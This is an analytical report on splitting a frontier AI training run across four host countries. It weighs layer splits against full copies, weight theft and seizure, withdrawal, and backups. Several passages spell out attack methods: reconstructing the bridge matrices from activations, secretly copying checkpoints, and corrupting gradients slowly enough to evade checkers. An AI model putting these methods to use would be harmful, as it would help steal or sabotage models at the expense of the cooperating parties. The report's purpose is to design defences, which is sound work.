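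Long and colleagues also tested whether a thief could repair mismatched pieces by training them further. They took a Llama model with a billion weights, treated each layer as a separate stage and combined stages from different points in training. The combined model had a perplexity above 60,000, no better than a model with random weights. Reducing its perplexity to 20 took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to reach 20 from scratch. If this held for the example run, a thief with mismatched pieces from all four sites would still need the equivalent of 60 days on all of the sites' chips.

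### Why states are harder to stop than volunteers

The 60 percent figure probably does not apply to a split among four countries. The experiment broke every connection between layers, while this split would break only three, and the layers within each site would still fit together. The thief could keep nearly all the weights fixed and train only three bridge matrices, which total about 2 billion numbers, or 0.2 percent of the model. Long and colleagues did not test so few breaks, but repairing them should take far less compute.

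They also assume that an attacker controls a tiny share of the computers and that the network assigns these at random, but a host state controls a whole site for the entire run. It sees every transform at its own borders, and only software at the site ensures that they are deleted. If B's host secretly keeps a record, it can calculate the bridge matrices for two of the three borders. It could then fit A's layers to its own, no matter when A's were stolen.

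A host could even reconstruct a bridge matrix without knowing the transforms. If the same text passes through a finished model at two different times, the activations at a border differ only by the bridge matrix, and anyone with both sets can solve for it. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because a small participant can't choose what text the model processes and when. But a government could easily submit the same short book twice as an ordinary user and record what crosses its border. The activations for about 25,600 tokens, which take up 1.3 gigabytes, would be enough if they were sufficiently varied. During training the method would be less exact, because the weights also change between the two passes.

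The transforms also don't help if several hosts cooperate, because pieces they copy at the same moment fit together. A host that seizes only D gets 13 layers with or without the transforms.

The transforms are still worth having against outside thieves. To steal the model, a spy agency would have to break into all four sites at almost the same moment, or break into them one at a time and also find the bridge matrices. The transforms take only 1.6 percent of training time, which makes them a worthwhile addition to a layer split, but they are not a reason to believe that the split is safe from its own hosts.

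The evidence is limited even against thieves. Long and colleagues simulated the whole system on single machines and did not study attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory use. They also warn that models of this kind are harder to inspect or disable, which could help people who want to run a harmful model beyond anyone's reach. In a split run, the parties could agree to let safety researchers examine the activations at every site, but no country could do a full inspection alone.

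### A site that sends wrong numbers

A layer split also gives each host more power to spoil the model. With full copies, the synchronizer can compare the sites' updates and ignore one that looks wrong. In a layer split, no other site does the same calculations as D, so if D sends corrupted gradients back, C, B and A will all train on them.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing trusted checkers between stages. Each checker keeps a running average of the activations and gradients passing through it, and flags any participant whose numbers differ too much from that average. In tests with models of up to 4 billion weights and up to 176 machines, the method caught most of the attacks that would have seriously harmed training.

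But the method assumes that fewer than half the machines in each stage are dishonest and that the first and last stages are honest. A government that controls a site controls all the machines in that stage. A checker would probably notice if D suddenly sent random numbers, but it might miss a slow change because the running average would follow it. The parties could guard against this by occasionally repeating a small, random sample of D's work elsewhere, but whoever did so would need a copy of D's layers.

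### Full copies inside protected hardware

The alternative to dividing the model is to give every site a full copy that its host cannot read. Some chips can keep data encrypted whenever it is outside the processor, and can prove to a distant computer which program they are running. The parties could send the decryption key only to chips that run the agreed training program. They could then use Decoupled DiLoCo, which needs little traffic between sites and tolerates missing ones. The staff at each site could operate the machines without being able to see their contents.

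The host has the machines, so it can open, measure and alter them, and keep trying for months with the help of a national laboratory. This kind of protection is much better at stopping a curious administrator or a network intruder than at stopping an owner with unlimited physical access. It also relies on secret keys that the chip's manufacturer controls, so the manufacturer's home government may be able to bypass it.

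If every site held the whole model on protected chips, a host that defeated the protection once would get the whole model, whereas in a layer split it would get only the layers at its site. The parties could also run a layer split on protected chips, so that a host would have to defeat the hardware to get even those layers.

### Using a model that stays divided

A finished model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. In a layer split, the activations have to pass through all four sites, and the last site has to send the chosen token back to the first before the next can begin. If this loop takes 80 milliseconds, enough for a signal to cross an ocean and return, one conversation gets at most 12.5 tokens per second, or about 12 after including the calculations at each site. A loop through more distant countries could easily take 200 milliseconds, which would mean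 fewer than 5 tokens per second.

More bandwidth or faster chips would not help much, because most of the delay is the time light takes to travel through the fibre. Long and colleagues cite a similar speed for Petals, which splits trained models across volunteers' computers. It reached 6 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion weights.

Twelve tokens per second is about nine English words per second, so the model would still write faster than most people read. The sites could also keep their chips busy by serving many conversations at once. But each answer would take longer, so more answers would be in progress at any time, each occupying memory. If a single data centre could write 100 tokens per second in each conversation, the divided model would need about eight times as many conversations open to produce the same total output.

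The delay matters much more for agents and for models that reason at length. Generating 100,000 tokens in sequence would take over two hours at 12 tokens per second, compared with 17 minutes at 100. Reinforcement learning would also slow down, because a 30,000-token attempt at a problem would take about 40 minutes. The sites could, however, work on thousands of attempts in parallel.

A small draft model could recover some of the speed. It runs at one site and guesses the next several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. If each loop through the sites produced four tokens on average, the speed would rise to about 50 tokens per second. The draft model can be weak enough that losing it to a host would not matter.

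Even so, every party would have reason to want a complete copy at home, especially for military or commercial work in which competitors' models respond several times faster than a split one. If they assemble one after training, the layer split will have protected the model only during the 100-day run.

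## What a host state gets by seizing one site

A host state that seizes its site during the example run gets the same chips and power supply however the parties have divided the work, but how much of the model it gets depends on that division.

| Item | Full-copy split | Layer split |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 4,500 at A, 900 at D | The same |
| Power | About 12 megawatts at A, 2.4 at D | The same |
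| Weights | All of them (2 terabytes) | 64 layers at A (1 terabyte), 13 at D (0.2 terabytes) |
| Optimizer memory | All of it (8 terabytes) | Only for the site's own layers (4 terabytes at A, 0.8 at D) |
| Training data | The site's own share (10 trillion tokens at A, 2 trillion at D) | The full text at A and D, normally none at B and C |
| Code and know-how | The training program, its settings and the logs | Nearly the same |
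| Staff | Those who cannot or will not leave the country | The same |

The host state gains little from seizing the power supply, because most sites already draw on its grid. The training program takes up almost no space but could be valuable, because it contains the model's architecture and the settings that worked. A government with enough chips could use it to start a new run.

In a full-copy split that uses Decoupled DiLoCo, the seized weights would be almost current, because no part of the model would have gone much more than ten minutes without the other sites' contributions. The synchronizer holds the outer optimizer's memory, but a host that trains alone doesn't need it.

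The weights alone are enough to use the model, but to continue training, the host would also want the optimizer memory. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls it essential for a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving it out can cause large spikes or noisy updates. For a government that already has the weights, lacking the optimizer memory would probably cause only a minor delay, because Adam's average of squared gradients reaches back roughly 1/(1 − β₂) steps. At the common setting of 0.999, that is 1,000 steps, or about seven hours at the full run's speed. A's host, with half the chips, could rebuild the average in about 14 hours, and D's in three days. Protecting the optimizer memory but not the weights would therefore help the other parties very little.

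If the model is split by layer, a host state that seizes one site would get a working checkpoint of the layers trained there. In the training system in *ZeroLock* (2026), for instance, every stage saves its own weights, optimizer memory and progress. That is enough to resume training those layers if the rest of the model is available.

The smallest site can receive more data in a layer split than in a full-copy split, because the first and last sites in a layer split both need the whole training text. In a full-copy split, D's host would lack about 7 trillion of the tokens it needed for the last 40 days. It could fill the gap with public text, though perhaps not of the same quality.

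### How long a host needs to finish alone

For a host with a complete checkpoint, the time to completion is

days to finish = R / (s + h)

R is the work remaining when the host seizes its site, measured in the days the whole run would need to finish it. If the host seizes the site on day 60 of a 100-day run, R is 40. The seized site's share of the run's computing power is s, and h is the host's other computing power as a fraction of the whole run's.

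| Host's other computing power | A's host | B's or C's host | D's host |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| Equal to the whole run | 27 days | 33 days | 36 days |
| Eight times the whole run | 4.7 days | 4.9 days | 4.9 days |

If the hosts have no other chips, D's host needs five times as long as A's to finish the run. If they have plenty of other chips at home, the way the run was divided hardly matters. If A's host adds national capacity equal to the whole run, it finishes in 27 days, sooner than the 40 days the joint run still needed. Dividing the chips therefore delays a host that has the weights, but does not stop one with many chips of its own.

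Many countries could be large hosts in this sense. The example run would occupy roughly 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips at typical efficiency. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the run needs about 0.2 percent of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the world's total is divided the same way, all other countries together have enough for nearly 90 such runs.

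In data from May 2025, Epoch AI describes Germany, Japan and France as marginal in AI computing. But even a country with half a percent of the world's total would have enough for more than two of the example runs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announcements of much larger sites, with 5 gigawatts in the Emirates, 4 in South Korea and 3.6 in Canada. Developers may never build all of these, but one gigawatt would power about 40 runs like the example.

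Each country's other chips matter less in a larger run. If the parties used eight times the computation over the same 100 days, those chips would count for an eighth as much in the formula. The same four shares could therefore contain a medium-sized country in a very large run but not in a small one.

The formula somewhat overstates what the host could do, because it assumes that the host can start at once, that all its chips work equally well and that it has enough data. Chips in several places would need a fast network or a training method that requires little communication, and the government would have to take many of the chips from companies that were using them. The host is unlikely to have much trouble resuming from the checkpoint. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes checkpoints that do not depend on how the chips were arranged, so the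 next run can use a different layout. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions WeChat-YATT, a system that can resume training on a different number of chips.

The delay is still useful against a small host. D's host, working alone, would finish on day 460 instead of day 100. If the compute used in frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest new runs by then would use about five times as much as those on day 100. D's host would have a good model, but probably not one that gave it an advantage over the other parties.

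### A secret copy can come first

At 100 gigabits per second, transferring the 2 terabytes of weights out of a site takes 160 seconds, and transferring the full 12-terabyte checkpoint takes 16 minutes. Even at 20 gigabits per second, which would comfortably serve Decoupled DiLoCo in the example, the weights take about 13 minutes.

A host could send the copy to another data centre in the same country, and partners who monitor only the international cables would not see the transfer.

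A host could easily copy the model before openly seizing its site, and a large host with a full copy may not need to seize anything. If it copies the checkpoint on day 60 of a 100-day run and has national capacity equal to that of the whole run, it can finish training on its own chips in 40 days while its site continues to take part in the joint run. Both runs would end on day 100, and the partners might never learn of the host's run. With eight times that capacity, the host would finish on day 65.

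When a host openly seizes its site, its partners should assume that it already has whatever was stored there. They should also be wary of treating the absence of a seizure as a sign that the model is safe, because a government that wanted the model more than the building would have good reason to keep the site running normally.

### What half the layers are worth

In a layer split, A's host gets the first 64 of 128 layers. No published experiment seems to cover someone who holds only one unbroken half of a very large model. The closest evidence comes from research on shrinking models by removing layers and on repairing training runs that have lost layers.

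Losing consecutive layers is particularly damaging. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 versions of four models, each with some layers missing. Removing even the least harmful block of eight or more consecutive layers gave a perplexity 18 to 588 percent higher than removing the same number from the best scattered positions.

Su and colleagues repaired much of this damage by replacing the missing layers with a simple linear calculation. But they fitted it to activations from the intact model, which the host of one site does not have. A host that took part in the run could have recorded the activations crossing its own border, but A's host would not have seen the output of layer 128. The hosts of B, C and D could not use the repair because it cannot replace a block that starts at the first layer.

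Even with the repair and a careful choice of layers, large gaps lowered test scores substantially. An intact Qwen model with 14 billion weights averaged 73 percent on five multiple-choice tests. With 15 of its 40 layers removed, the best version scored 48 percent, compared with 35 percent for guessing. A newer model with 27 billion weights did better, falling from 73 to 60 percent after losing the same proportion of its layers. Larger models may tolerate gaps more easily, so these results could understate how useful half of a trillion-weight model would be.

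A's half is probably the most useful part to have. In all four models that Su and colleagues studied exhaustively, a few layers were so important that removing any pair of them more than doubled perplexity, and these were usually near the start. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that removing later layers barely lowered scores on question answering, although it disrupted the prediction of the next token. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that the second half of the layers is important for refining each prediction. But D's 13 layers would have nothing meaningful to refine without the 115 before them.

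Multiple-choice scores can make a damaged model look better than it is. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then retrained them. A Llama model with 8 billion weights regained about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 percent on tasks such as mathematics, programming and summarizing.

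They then retrained the damaged models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Llama model's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, still well below the intact model's 79.3. They also tested Minitron, a published model whose developers had removed half the layers and retrained it on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training, it kept 49 percent of the original model's score on GSM8K and 34 percent on a programming test.

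Minitron is the closest match to A's half, but the comparison is inexact. Its developers chose which layers to keep and used the intact model as a teacher, and A's host could do neither. But A's host would have thousands of chips and could train for far longer. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

Research on recovering lost pipeline stages addresses almost the same problem from the developer's side. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights in four or six stages and simulated the loss of whole stages. They replaced each lost stage with a weighted average of its two neighbours, then continued training. Their timings imply that a model with 500 million weights needed 10,000 steps without failures, 14,500 when the chance of losing a stage was 5 percent per hour, and 22,000 when it was 16 percent.

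This method relies on a missing stage having neighbours on both sides, so it cannot restore consecutive stages that disappear together, and the basic version cannot restore the first or last stage. A host that seizes one site faces both problems because it lacks every stage outside its border, including the first, the last or both.

The seized layers could still be a useful start for a new model. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) compares two models of the same design, one built from layers of a trained Llama model and the other started from random weights. After training on about 120 billion tokens, the Llama-based model was more accurate on all the tests. Developers also grow deep models from shallower ones, as in *UpLoop* (2026), which copies layers together with their optimizer memory. But *UpLoop* starts from a complete shallow model,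 whereas A's layers were trained to produce inputs for 64 later layers that A's host doesn't have.

A's host would need between 80 and 200 days to finish the run on its seized chips, depending on how much A's half is worth. If the half were worthless, the host would have to redo all 100 days of work, which would take 200 days. If it were worth half of the 60 days' work already done, 70 days of work would remain, which would take 140 days. A full copy would leave 40 days of work, which would take 80 days. The 140-day figure is a guess, because nobody has measured how much training such a half saves at this scale.

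A large host could ignore the seized layers and train the model from scratch. With national capacity equal to that of the whole run, A's host could finish in 67 days. With eight times that capacity, it would need 12 days, compared with about 5 if it had a full checkpoint. Splitting the layers makes a large host repeat the work already done, but it cannot stop a country that could have trained the model alone.

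### Early, late or after the model is finished

In a full-copy split, an early seizure gives the host little besides the chips and code. After a seizure on day 10, A's host would need another 180 days to finish the run alone, and D's host would need 900. After a seizure on day 90, they would need 20 and 100 days. Each day the joint run continues saves A's host two days of working alone and D's host ten.

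The parties should therefore worry about a large host throughout the run, and about a small one mainly towards the end. A host gets the finished model soonest by cooperating until the end, unless its chips at the site and elsewhere have more combined capacity than those used for the whole run, in which case it can finish sooner alone. For example, if A's host had national capacity equal to that of the whole run and seized its site on day 60, it would finish on day 87.

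A host might also decide that the unfinished model is good enough. By day 17, the example run would have used about as much computation as GPT-4's training, and by day 60 more than three times as much. The host would still have to use reinforcement learning to turn this model into a useful assistant, and the missing 40 days of training would make the model somewhat worse.

After training, limiting a host's share of the chips hardly protects the other parties, because using a model takes far less computing power than training one. The finished weights would fit in the memory of a single rack of GB200-generation chips, so even site D could run dozens of copies. If every site has a complete model installed, a host that seizes its site gets a working frontier model the same day, whether the parties trained it with a full-copy split or a layer split.

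A host state can seize a complete copy of the model from one site even before training ends, because sites that generate attempts for reinforcement learning usually hold complete copies. Splitting the model's layers across countries protects against this only if the parties keep the model split during both reinforcement learning and use, which would make both slower.

### What the host does not get

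Seizing a site does not give the host a supply of new chips. Stanford HAI notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. Huawei in China is the best-known alternative, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A host that could no longer buy from TSMC's customers, such as Nvidia, would find it hard to replace broken chips.

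But A's host might not have to replace much hardware before the model was finished. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* assumes in its simulations that each chip is interrupted about once a year. At that rate, A's 4,500 chips would have about 12 interruptions a day. *SCOUT* (2026) explains that restarting a program often clears a software failure, but operators have to repair, replace or exclude faulty hardware. Even if a tenth of the chips failed permanently each year, the host would lose only about 2 percent of them in 80 days. Spare parts at the site would reduce the loss further.

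Some chips would also be smuggled past export restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is almost 19 times what the example run needs.

The lack of new chips would hurt more over several years. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A host that couldn't buy new chips would keep the ones it seized but fall behind countries that could. It would also stop receiving software fixes from the manufacturer and any improvements the other parties made to the model.

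Outside staff may be the hardest thing for a small host to replace. Technicians at the site can keep the machines running, but they may not know why the training loss has suddenly risen or which change to the data caused it. If the researchers who make those decisions work in the other three countries, the host gets their code and logs but not their judgement. It would need that judgement most during reinforcement learning, when it would have to choose new problems and ways of scoring the answers. D's host might have nobody who had done that for a model of this size.

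## Whether one site can stop the run by withdrawing

A host state that cannot use its share of a run may still be able to disrupt it for everyone else. A withdrawal can slow the run, pause it or destroy it. A slowed run continues with fewer chips. A paused run has stopped, but the remaining parties can still get everything they need to resume. A destroyed run has lost weights that nobody else saved, so the parties must repeat the training that produced them. The damage a site can do depends more on how the parties divided the model than on how many chips the site has.

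### When every step waits for every site

In a full-copy split with ordinary data parallelism, the sites combine their gradients at the end of every step. If D withdraws, A, B and C finish their parts of the batch and then wait for gradients from D that never arrive. Much training software fixes the list of participants at the start, so the operators have to stop the run, rebuild the connections and reload the last checkpoint.

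Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full restart takes up to 10 minutes at that scale, where something fails about every 18 minutes. The system it describes divides the chips into replicas, each with a full copy of the model, and drops any replica that fails. The researchers tested it on 98,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 12 replicas, so each replica had about 8 percent of the computing power, close to D's share of the example run. When they shut one replica down, the others stalled for about three minutes and then continued at their normal speed. The others stalled for about another 100 seconds when it rejoined.

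If each site holds a full copy of the model, the others can fairly easily continue the run when one withdraws. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that every participant already has the model and that the gradients of any number of participants can be added up. An earlier Meta paper, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), describes a coordinator that regroups the remaining replicas so that they can continue training.

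A withdrawal seems to do little harm to the finished model. In smaller tests with 256 chips, Salpekar and colleagues removed up to three replicas at once, for as long as 4,000 steps, and saw no clear difference in training loss or test scores. They recommend multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas that remain. Under that rule, the parties would lower the rate by 5 percent after losing D and by 29 percent after losing A.

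Plain DiLoCo has the same weakness, but the other sites detect a lost site only at their next exchange. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, one failed link can abort the whole exchange, and the sites have to retry because skipping the exchange could make training unstable.

A host can do more harm by slowing a synchronous run than by leaving it. If D ran at half speed, every step of the run would take 52 seconds instead of 26. Meta's system treats a replica as failed only after 60 seconds, so a similar limit would not detect the slowdown. If D slowed down from day 60, it would add 40 days to the run, while leaving that day would add about four. The parties should agree in advance on a minimum speed and on who may exclude a site that falls below it.

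### The quorum rule

In Decoupled DiLoCo, sites train separately and a synchronizer merges their results piece by piece, without having to wait for a missing site. Under the rule in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the operators choose a quorum K, the minimum number of the M learners that must report before a merge. Once K have reported, the synchronizer allows a short grace period for the others, then merges what it has and gives absent learners a weight of zero.

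Under Google's weighting, D contributes only 3 percent of the merged update in the example run, so the update hardly changes if D drops out. If A drops out, B and C contribute 44 percent each and D contributes 11 percent.

Stopping the synchronizer takes M − K + 1 withdrawals. With four sites and K = 1, all four would have to leave. With K = 3, two would be enough, and with K = 4, any one site could stop it. Sites count equally toward the quorum regardless of size, so D counts as much as A.

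Google used K = 1 in most of its experiments. In a test with eight learners of different speeds, K = 1 gave an average score of 25.7 on image tasks without a grace period and 37.0 with one. Waiting for all eight learners gave 37.6, but the chips then did useful work only 84 percent of the time.

### The failure experiments

Google simulated much larger systems than it used, assuming that each chip is interrupted about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, that means an interruption every 26 seconds. Google used elastic data parallelism as the comparison, which can continue on fewer chips after a failure but pauses all the chips while it adjusts.

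| Learners (1.2 million simulated chips) | Useful work, as a share of available chip time | Time during which training continued somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (elastic data parallelism) | 58% | 59% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 82% | 99% |
| 8 | 88% | 100% |
| 16 | 93% | 100% |

Google also trained a 5-billion-weight model under the simulated failures. With eight learners, it averaged 69.8 percent on text tasks and 58.6 percent on image tasks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 percent for elastic data parallelism. The 58 percent is a fairer comparison for the 88 percent of useful time than the 27 percent used in Douillard's announcement, because the 27 percent is for data parallelism that cannot shrink at all.

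Ordinary methods can handle random chip failures in a run the size of the example. Losing a whole site is more relevant to withdrawal, and Douillard reports that training continued after entire learners were lost, and that they later rejoined.

The closest test to a large withdrawal was a Google run designed to use spare chips whenever they were free. It kept four learners throughout and had up to twelve more come and go, so it repeatedly lost three quarters of its learners. The resulting 2-billion-weight model scored 60.7 on text and 46.1 on images, compared with 60.6 and 46.2 for a run with four learners throughout. This is good evidence that a full-copy run can survive a large loss, although the learners were probably more alike than sites A and D.

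A site could cause more trouble by returning than by leaving. A returning learner copies the weights and optimizer memory from another learner, and Google allows 24 steps for this, or about 10 minutes in the example. Copying 12 terabytes in that time requires a connection of about 150 gigabits per second. At 20 gigabits per second, the copy would take 80 minutes, so the parties would have to relax the limit or make the other sites wait.

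### How much later the run finishes

If the remaining sites can continue, the time they need is

days to finish = R / (1 − s)

where R is the number of days the full run still needed and s is the share of computing power lost. The table gives the delay compared with the original plan.

| Site that withdraws | On day 10 | On day 60 | On day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (10%) | 10 days | 4 days | 1 day |
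| B or C (20%) | 23 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| A (50%) | 90 days | 40 days | 10 days |

The others can shorten the delay by adding chips, because Decoupled DiLoCo can take on a new learner in the middle of a run.

The formula assumes that the remaining sites can get the withdrawn site's unused data. On day 60, A would still have 4 trillion tokens to process, and the others would need copies of them or a substitute. If D had joined on condition that its national records never left the country, the run would lose D's last 800 billion tokens when D withdrew. That is 4 percent of the run's data, so the loss would matter mainly if those records covered something the other data did not, such as a language.

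### Why a small site can stop a layer split

In a layer split, every token has to pass through every site. If D withdraws, no token can reach the end of the model, so the run can't calculate a loss or send back a gradient. A, B and C stop within one step. D, which has a tenth of the chips, can stop the run as surely as A, which has half.

A quorum does not help, because no other site does D's work. D can also slow the whole run by working slowly, and the others cannot simply exclude it. Long and colleagues note that volunteer networks avoid this problem by keeping replicas of each group of layers. But in a split run, a replica of D's layers in another country would give that country's government D's part of the model.

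Whether the stop is permanent depends on who has a backup. If the only copy of D's 13 layers is at D, its host can destroy 60 days of joint work by wiping some drives. A government that supplied a tenth of the chips could also threaten to delete its layers unless the others changed the terms.

### Backups of the missing layers

Blagoev and colleagues compare several ways to recover a lost group of layers. The simplest is to save checkpoints to outside storage. Another is redundant computation, in which each site also stores the next site's layers and repeats part of that site's work. If a site withdraws, the one storing its layers can take over at once, but in their tests each step took 151 seconds instead of 91. At that rate the example run would take about 165 days.

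Redundant computation was faster overall than checkpoints in their tests, but only because they assumed that each group of layers had at least a 5 percent chance of failing every hour. Governments would withdraw far less often, so checkpoints suit a split run better. Meta saves one every 100 steps, which would be every 43 minutes in the example. Sending each one abroad would take about 4 gigabits per second for D's layers and 19 for A's, far less than the 950 that already cross each border in an uncompressed layer split.

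All four sites should save their layers at the same step and keep the earlier version until the next set is complete. Otherwise D's restored layers might not match the others. This is essential if the parties use the secret transforms that Long and colleagues propose, because layers saved at different steps are then incompatible.

Keeping a readable backup of one site's layers in another country partly undoes the split. If site A stored site B's layers, A's host state could seize 90 of the 128 layers instead of 64.

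Encryption can reduce this risk, because a backup doesn't have to be usable until someone needs it. Each site could encrypt its backup, send it to the other three and divide the key among them by Shamir's method. The parties would then have to choose how many of the three must agree to unlock it:

- If all three must agree, the run can survive one withdrawal, but a second government can block the recovery by refusing its part of the key. No two governments could assemble the model.
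- If two are enough, the run can survive one withdrawal and one refusal. But any two governments could unlock the backups of the other two sites and so obtain the whole model.

D could also fill its backup with random numbers instead of its layers, and the others would discover this only when they tried to restore it. They could check by opening a backup now and then, but this would reveal the layers to whoever checked it unless they did so on protected chips.

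After the layers are restored, the remaining sites also have to run them. If C took over all of D's layers, it would have 30 percent of the work and 20 percent of the chips, and the last 40 days of the run would take 59. To finish in the 44 days that the formula gives, the parties would have to redistribute the layers, with about 71 at A, 29 at B and 28 at C. If A withdrew, B and C would each need about 51 layers and D 26. Each withdrawal therefore leaves the remaining hosts with more of the model to seize.

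If nobody saved the departing site's layers, the remaining sites might still recover some of the work. Blagoev and colleagues' method replaces lost layers with an average of their neighbours, which could in principle work for B or C because each has neighbours on both sides. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights that frequently lost layers, perplexity after 30,000 steps was 17.6, compared with 16.1 without failures. But the groups of layers in that test were equal in size, while A has 64 layers and C has 25, and nobody has tried the method on a model near this scale.

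A and D have only one neighbour each, so an extended version of the method swaps A with B, and C with D, for half of the training data. Each group in a pair thus learns to do the other's job. In a split run, this would presumably also make B's layers more useful to a host that seized them.

### The synchronizer as a stopping point

With Decoupled DiLoCo, the sites no longer depend on each other at every step, but they all depend on the synchronizer. Google expects the synchronizer's processors to be very reliable, and it simulated failures only in the AI chips. It also divides the synchronizer into one part per learner and assumes that each part keeps running when its learner is gone. If every country hosted its own part, a withdrawal could remove a learner and its part of the synchronizer at once.

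A government that hosts the whole synchronizer can switch it off and interrupt the joint run. The sites would keep training at first, because learners never wait for the synchronizer, but their copies of the model would start to drift apart. In DiLoCo's early experiments, small models lost little quality even with 1,000 steps between exchanges, so the other sites would probably have several hours to start a replacement synchronizer before their models lost much quality.

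A replacement synchronizer would need the shared weights and the outer optimizer's memory, about 8 terabytes together. Every site already has nearly current weights. The optimizer's memory mostly reflects the last ten rounds, or less than two hours of training, so the remaining sites could resume training without it. In a full-copy split, the parties can store the synchronizer's checkpoints at every site without revealing anything new, and losing the synchronizer should then only pause the run. They should also agree beforehand where the replacement will run, because a dispute over the location could last longer than the repair.

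The parties could instead do without a central synchronizer. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a method in which sites exchange results directly with a few others at a time. A failed exchange affects only the sites involved if the software can skip or reschedule it. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, a training network that keeps the official record of a run's progress in a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. No single host can withhold that record, but a host can still withhold its chips.

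Running several coordinators creates a different problem. *Assumptions and Recommendations*, part of the documentation for the widely used training framework PyTorch, warns that replicas connected to different coordinators can form two separate groups, each operating as if it were the real run. If A's host left and started its own synchronizer, A would continue with one version of the model while B, C and D continued with another.

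PyTorch suggests requiring a majority of the replicas for training to continue. If each site had one vote, B, C and D could continue but A could not. If votes were proportional to computing power, each side would have exactly 50 percent, so both would have to stop.

A layer split doesn't need this kind of synchronizer, but it can have other central controls. In Pluralis's system, a program called the Authorizer controls which machines may join and which layers they hold. Avraham and colleagues explain that it gives each machine a signed credential with an expiry date, which other machines can check without contacting the Authorizer. If the Authorizer's host switched it off, the existing machines could continue until their credentials expired.

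### Stops that are only written in software

Suppose the parties set K = 4 so that any government can stop a full-copy run by withdrawing. If D leaves, the synchronizer stops. But A, B and C still have the weights, the code and most of the data, so whoever controls those sites can set K to 3 and restart. In PyTorch, this minimum number of replicas is an ordinary setting. The remaining parties can also get around expired credentials and missing signatures by installing software that doesn't check for them.

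If a layer's weights exist only in another country, no software change can supply them. A designer can tell whether a veto is physical by asking what the other parties would need from the absent site to continue. They would need at most some data if every site holds a full copy of the model and the synchronizer state is saved, but they would need the site's layers if the model is split by layer with no backup abroad.

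Protected chips that run only the agreed program would make a software veto harder to remove, but hosts that have the chips might still be able to remove it. A physical veto is stronger but more dangerous, because it can take effect without the host choosing to use it. If D has the only copy of its layers, a fire or missile strike there can destroy the run even if all four governments want it to continue.

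## What the other countries can achieve against a host that has seized its site

When a host state seizes its site, the other governments still control their own sites. They can switch these off or try to finish the run without the host. Stopping the seized site is much harder. Either the machines there must still respond to a command from abroad, or the other governments must persuade or force the host to stop.

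The other countries can hurt the host by stopping their own sites only if the host needs those sites to continue training, as it does in a layer split. In a full-copy split, stopping them would leave the host as the only country still training.

### Three seizures on day 60

The table shows how long each side would need to finish the example run after a seizure on day 60 if nobody added chips. For the layer split, it assumes that each site has stored an encrypted backup of its layers at the other three, whose governments each hold part of the key.

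| Who seizes | Seizing side, full copies | The others, full copies | Layer split with backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's host | 400 days | 44 days | Only the others can finish |
| A's host | 80 days | 80 days | Only the others can finish |
| The hosts of A and B together | 57 days | 133 days | Both sides or neither, depending on the key |

If D's host seizes its site, the others should exclude D and carry on. They finish four days late and gain nothing by stopping their own sites. Withholding chips and repairs would barely slow D's host. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would need about 425 days to finish the run instead of 400. Sanctions are more promising, because they would have over a year to work and a small economy probably depends on trade with the other three. All this assumes that D's host has few other chips.

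If A's host seizes half the computing power in a full-copy split, both sides finish on day 140. The others' best response is probably to add chips. With as much extra computing power as the whole run used, they would finish 27 days after the seizure, but A's host could do the same. Withholding repairs would delay A's host by about one day in 80. If A's host is the United States, the others could also refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment, but this would affect its chip supply over years.

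The remaining option is force. Forethought mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war as threats that some countries could make if the United States pursued AGI alone. Disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, according to Brookings, so an attacker would not need to destroy the chips. But few governments would believe a threat by medium-sized allies to bomb a nuclear power. A strike would also leave intact any copy of the weights stored in another building.

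In a layer split with backups, B, C and D can combine their parts of the key, restore A's 64 layers and finish the run in 80 days. A's host has only one part of the key to each of the other backups, so it cannot restore the 64 layers it lacks. It would have to train replacements, which only a host with many other chips could do quickly.

Two hosts acting together are much harder to resist. With full copies, A and B finish well before C and D. Sanctions are also weaker, because the two can trade with each other and fewer countries are left to impose them. In a layer split, A and B hold 90 of the 128 layers, and the outcome depends on how many of the three key holders must agree to unlock a backup. If two are enough, each side can unlock the other's layers, and A and B finish first because they have more chips. If all three must agree, neither side can get the missing layers, so the run ends.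 The parties must choose this rule before they know who will side with whom.

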